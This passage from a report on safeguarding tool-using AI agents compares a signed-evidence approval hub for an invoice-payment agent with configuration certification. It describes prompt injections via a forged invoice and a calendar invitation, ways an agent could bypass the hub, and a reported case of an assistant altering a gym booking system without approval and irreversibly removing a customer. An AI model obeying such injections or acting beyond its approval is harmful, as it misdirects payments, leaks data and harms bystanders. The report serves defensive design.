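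2. The agent collects signed statements from the testing service, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each statement includes the request number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures against keys it already holds. It also checks that the request numbers match, that no statement has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must have approved it, no review comment may be unresolved, and the scanner must have found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.
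5. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub deploys the software itself or gives the agent a permit for that one act. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals later alterations.

The agent can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. It can't reuse last week's test result either, since that has a different request number. An outsider with the log can check the signatures, rerun the rule and get the same decision.

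In the printed example, however, the testing service's statement records that the tests passed with 94.2% coverage but not which version of the code it tested. Unless the service looks up the version from the request number, an agent could have one version tested and deploy another. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but reports no attack tests, which might reveal such problems.

### One payment by the invoice agent

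Suppose a supplier emails invoice 2291 for £4,200. The agent asks the hub to pay that amount to the account ending 4471. Only the hub has a credential that can release payments, and the clerk's approval becomes one of the pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Who signs it | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The order is open, with £4,200 left to pay | Ledger | The payment is no higher than this |
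| Nobody has paid invoice 2291 | Ledger | No earlier payment |
| The goods have arrived | Warehouse system | Delivery recorded |
| The supplier's account ends in 4471 | Supplier database | The same account as in the request, on file for at least 90 days |
| The clerk has seen the supplier, amount and account | Clerk | Approval |
| The manager has seen them too | Manager | Approval, if the payment is above £10,000 |

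If hidden instructions in a forged invoice lead the agent to enter an attacker's account number, the hub will reject the payment because the account doesn't match the supplier database. This is true regardless of which model read the invoice or how persuasive the instructions were.

However, a source can sign a false statement. A fraudster could phone the finance department, pretend to be the supplier and get the bank details changed. The database would then sign a statement with the fraudster's account number. The 90-day requirement gives the real supplier time to notice and complain.

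Facts can also change between the check and the act. If two copies of an invoice arrive together, the ledger could confirm that both are unpaid before the hub has paid either. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short expiry times or another check just before the act. It would be safer still if the payment system rejected a second payment for the same invoice number.

### Which of the six changes become harmless

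| Change | Could it cause a wrong payment? | What else could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New model version | Only if the evidence is wrong too | The agent may reject or overlook good invoices |
| 2. Open network access | Only if the evidence is wrong too | The agent can send ledger data anywhere, because that needs no approval |
| 3. Dispute skill | Yes, since an unjustified part payment is below the amount owed | Any emails the skill sends to suppliers need no approval |
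| 4. Rewritten tool description | Only if the evidence is wrong too | The agent may put ledger data into queries to the outside server |
| 5. Permission to release payments | Yes, because the agent can pay without asking the hub | The hub's log omits those payments |
| 6. Higher approval limit | Yes, since payments of £10,000 to £25,000 no longer need a manager | The hub enforces the new limit as reliably as the old one |

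The hub helps most with changes 1, 2 and 4. The company could install a new model version without fearing that the model would pay a stranger, but it would still want to test how well the model reads invoices.

Change 5 defeats this arrangement because the hub protects payments only while the agent has no other way to make them. The company therefore has to set up the payment system to accept releases from the agent only through the hub, and keep checking that setting. So approving each action still depends on one part of the configuration, the agent's permissions.

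The company also has to decide which acts need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system, without approval, to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. Few people would have thought to classify changing a gym's waiting list as a high-risk act.

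### Limiting credentials and permissions

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May 2026 from six national agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. One scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) resembles the invoice agent after change 5. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools, then exploits the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

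The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own keys. If the invoice agent shares an account with a reporting program, the company can't tell from the payment system's log which of them drafted a payment, and it can't block one without blocking the other. The agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running.

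Credentials should expire when the job is done, and an agent should get the authority for a high-impact act only when it needs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how to do this. The agent's first credential identifies only the software making the request. A separate service issues authority for a particular act after checking the user, the policy and the request. Someone who steals the first credential therefore can't use it to make a payment.

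Denial by default means the system refuses any agent, key or action that nobody has approved. It should check for approval on every request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions it received at startup. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, those permissions still let the agent change customers' accounts.

Surapani and colleagues also want the operator to reapprove an agent, or narrow its permissions, when it gets a new tool or a tool's description changes. They consider a change of model or prompt a reason to revoke the agent's credentials. These rules would cover changes 1 and 4, and change 3 if the dispute skill alters the prompt or adds tools. Their triggers for re-review are therefore much like a certifier's, even though their approach focuses on checking individual actions.

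Many companies may be far from meeting these recommendations. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems, though they warn that such surveys may be biased. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which probably excludes paying suppliers, even with every control in place.

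### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

On 28 September 2026, after the summer's test incidents, NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which is designed to enforce such limits. One of its two main parts, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes and controls their access to files, networks and other resources. The other, Sentry, monitors agents from separate hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

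HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* describes OpenShell, which runs an agent in a sandbox where it can reach the network only through a supervisor program. The agent can use outside services without seeing the credentials for them, and can request more network access from the supervisor. OpenShell also includes a prover, which uses formal logic to check the permissions a policy grants.

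This could help with change 5. If OpenShell kept the payment credential away from the agent and allowed only requests to the hub, the agent couldn't use its wider permission directly. But controlling network access doesn't reveal whether the company has already paid an invoice. Salfeld-Nebgen makes a similar distinction and recommends combining the two kinds of control.

Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles network traffic separately from the machine's main processor. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, it sits between the agent and its model. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can inspect requests and responses and, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to cross its boundary. HotHardware found few details behind the speed claim. It also reports that Sentry is available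 only on NVIDIA's own servers, so the invoice company could use OpenShell but probably not Sentry.

No independent test of the platform appears to be public yet. NVIDIA has announced more than 100 partners, including Anthropic and Red Hat, but partnerships aren't evidence that the controls work. An NVIDIA sandbox gave OpenClaw no clear advantage in Wei and colleagues' attack tests, but that result doesn't show how well Sentry works.

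NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to web browsers, which became safer when they isolated each page in its own sandbox. But while a browser can stop a malicious page from reading another tab, it can't stop someone from typing a password into a fake bank's website. Similarly, a sandbox can confine the invoice agent but can't ensure that its payments are correct.

### Permitted acts that add up to harm

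Suppose the invoice agent receives two invoices for £9,000 each, against one order for £18,000. Neither payment needs a manager's approval, although a single payment of £18,000 would. Because the hub receives both requests, it could require approval for any payment that takes the supplier's total for the week above £10,000. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub also issues a signed receipt for each completed act, so a later act can depend on an earlier one.

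Information leaks, such as emailing one supplier's prices to another, are harder to control. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits how much an agent may learn or disclose by combining permitted acts during a task. They also examined three possible set-ups for agents, including one on Amazon's cloud platform, and none had such a limit.

Where a check is placed determines what it can detect. In an example from the same review, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A check at the email service finds a valid credential and an outside address, which an email the user wanted could also have. A check in the harness can trace the request back to the invitation, but the agent can avoid this check if it has another route to the email service. Surapani and colleagues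 therefore recommend several layers of checks. Because the harness is part of the protection, someone still has to examine it.

### Wrong rules and tired approvers

The hub enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones. In Salfeld-Nebgen's second example, the rule bars prescriptions for patients under 18, so the hub would block one even for a child who urgently needed the drug. Similarly, the dispute skill's part payments satisfy the rule for the invoice agent, so the hub would approve them even if the company never meant to allow them.

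Still, a rule is much easier to examine than a model. It has a few conditions and always gives the same result for the same facts. The company can read all of it, run it on last year's payments and see which ones it would have blocked. Two tests, at £10,000 and £10,001, are enough to check the manager's limit, but no number of failed attacks on a model gives the same certainty.

Human approvers are less consistent. At 100 invoices a day and two minutes each, the clerk would spend more than three hours a day on approvals. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the clerk would see a fraudulent one about every ten working days, after hundreds of correct ones. Surapani and colleagues argue that people approve mechanically when they get too many requests, but give no measurements. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users more often approve everything automatically. This is consistent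 with fatigue, but those users may trust the agent more.

The usual reply is to ask people only about high-risk acts. Surapani and colleagues count payments as high-risk, so someone would still have to approve every payment the invoice agent makes. The company could instead let the hub approve small payments to established suppliers, and ask the clerk only about new suppliers, changed orders and larger amounts. If this left ten requests a day, the clerk would need only 20 minutes, but the other 90 payments would depend entirely on the ledger, the warehouse system and the supplier database.

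Surapani and colleagues would show the approver what the agent wants to do, with which data, and what material influenced it, instead of just asking "Allow this action?" The approver could allow the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse. For a payment, a warning that the account number came from an email would be more useful than another request for approval without context.

### The hub needs examining too

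The hub can release every payment, so a flaw in it could be more damaging than a flaw in the agent. An assessment like the one NCC Group did of FIOR's gateway would show whether the hub resists common attacks, but not whether it blocks the right payments. An examiner would also have to check the rule, the list of trusted sources and how each source protects its signing key.

Approving each action at a hub is probably less work than certifying every agent. One hub can serve many agents, its rule doesn't have to change when a model does, and an examiner can rerun its past decisions from the log. The log won't include payments that bypassed the hub, so the examiner should compare it with the bank's records. Hardware evidence of the kind TRACE describes could help show that the approved version of the hub was running.

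### When action checks can replace a configuration certificate

An action check can replace a certificate if the agent can do serious harm only through a few recognisable acts, independent sources can confirm the facts that make each act correct, and the agent can't perform those acts without going through the check. This might be true of a coding agent that works on public code and can't deploy anything itself. Its users would still care how good its code is, but they could judge that from the code.

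The invoice agent doesn't qualify as a whole, because it can leak ledger data without making a payment. It can also wrongly reject an invoice, and the hub won't detect this because it never receives a request. A certificate for this agent could therefore include the hub as one of its controls. The certifier would confirm that all payments go through the hub and test the hub's rule. After a new model version, the company would repeat the tests for data leaks and wrongly rejected invoices, but would need fewer tests for wrong payments.

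The hub can also use the certificate as evidence. Surapani and colleagues suggest credentials that stop working when an agent's prompt, model, tools or memory change, which covers more than Zhou's hash. The agencies similarly recommend that agents prove they are running unmodified code. For the invoice agent, the hub could require one more signed statement, confirming that the current manifest matches the certified one. Zhou's rule stops an agent altogether after an unannounced change. If the statement were missing after such a change, the hub could instead send every payment to the clerk until someone had reviewed the change, while letting the agent keep reading invoices.
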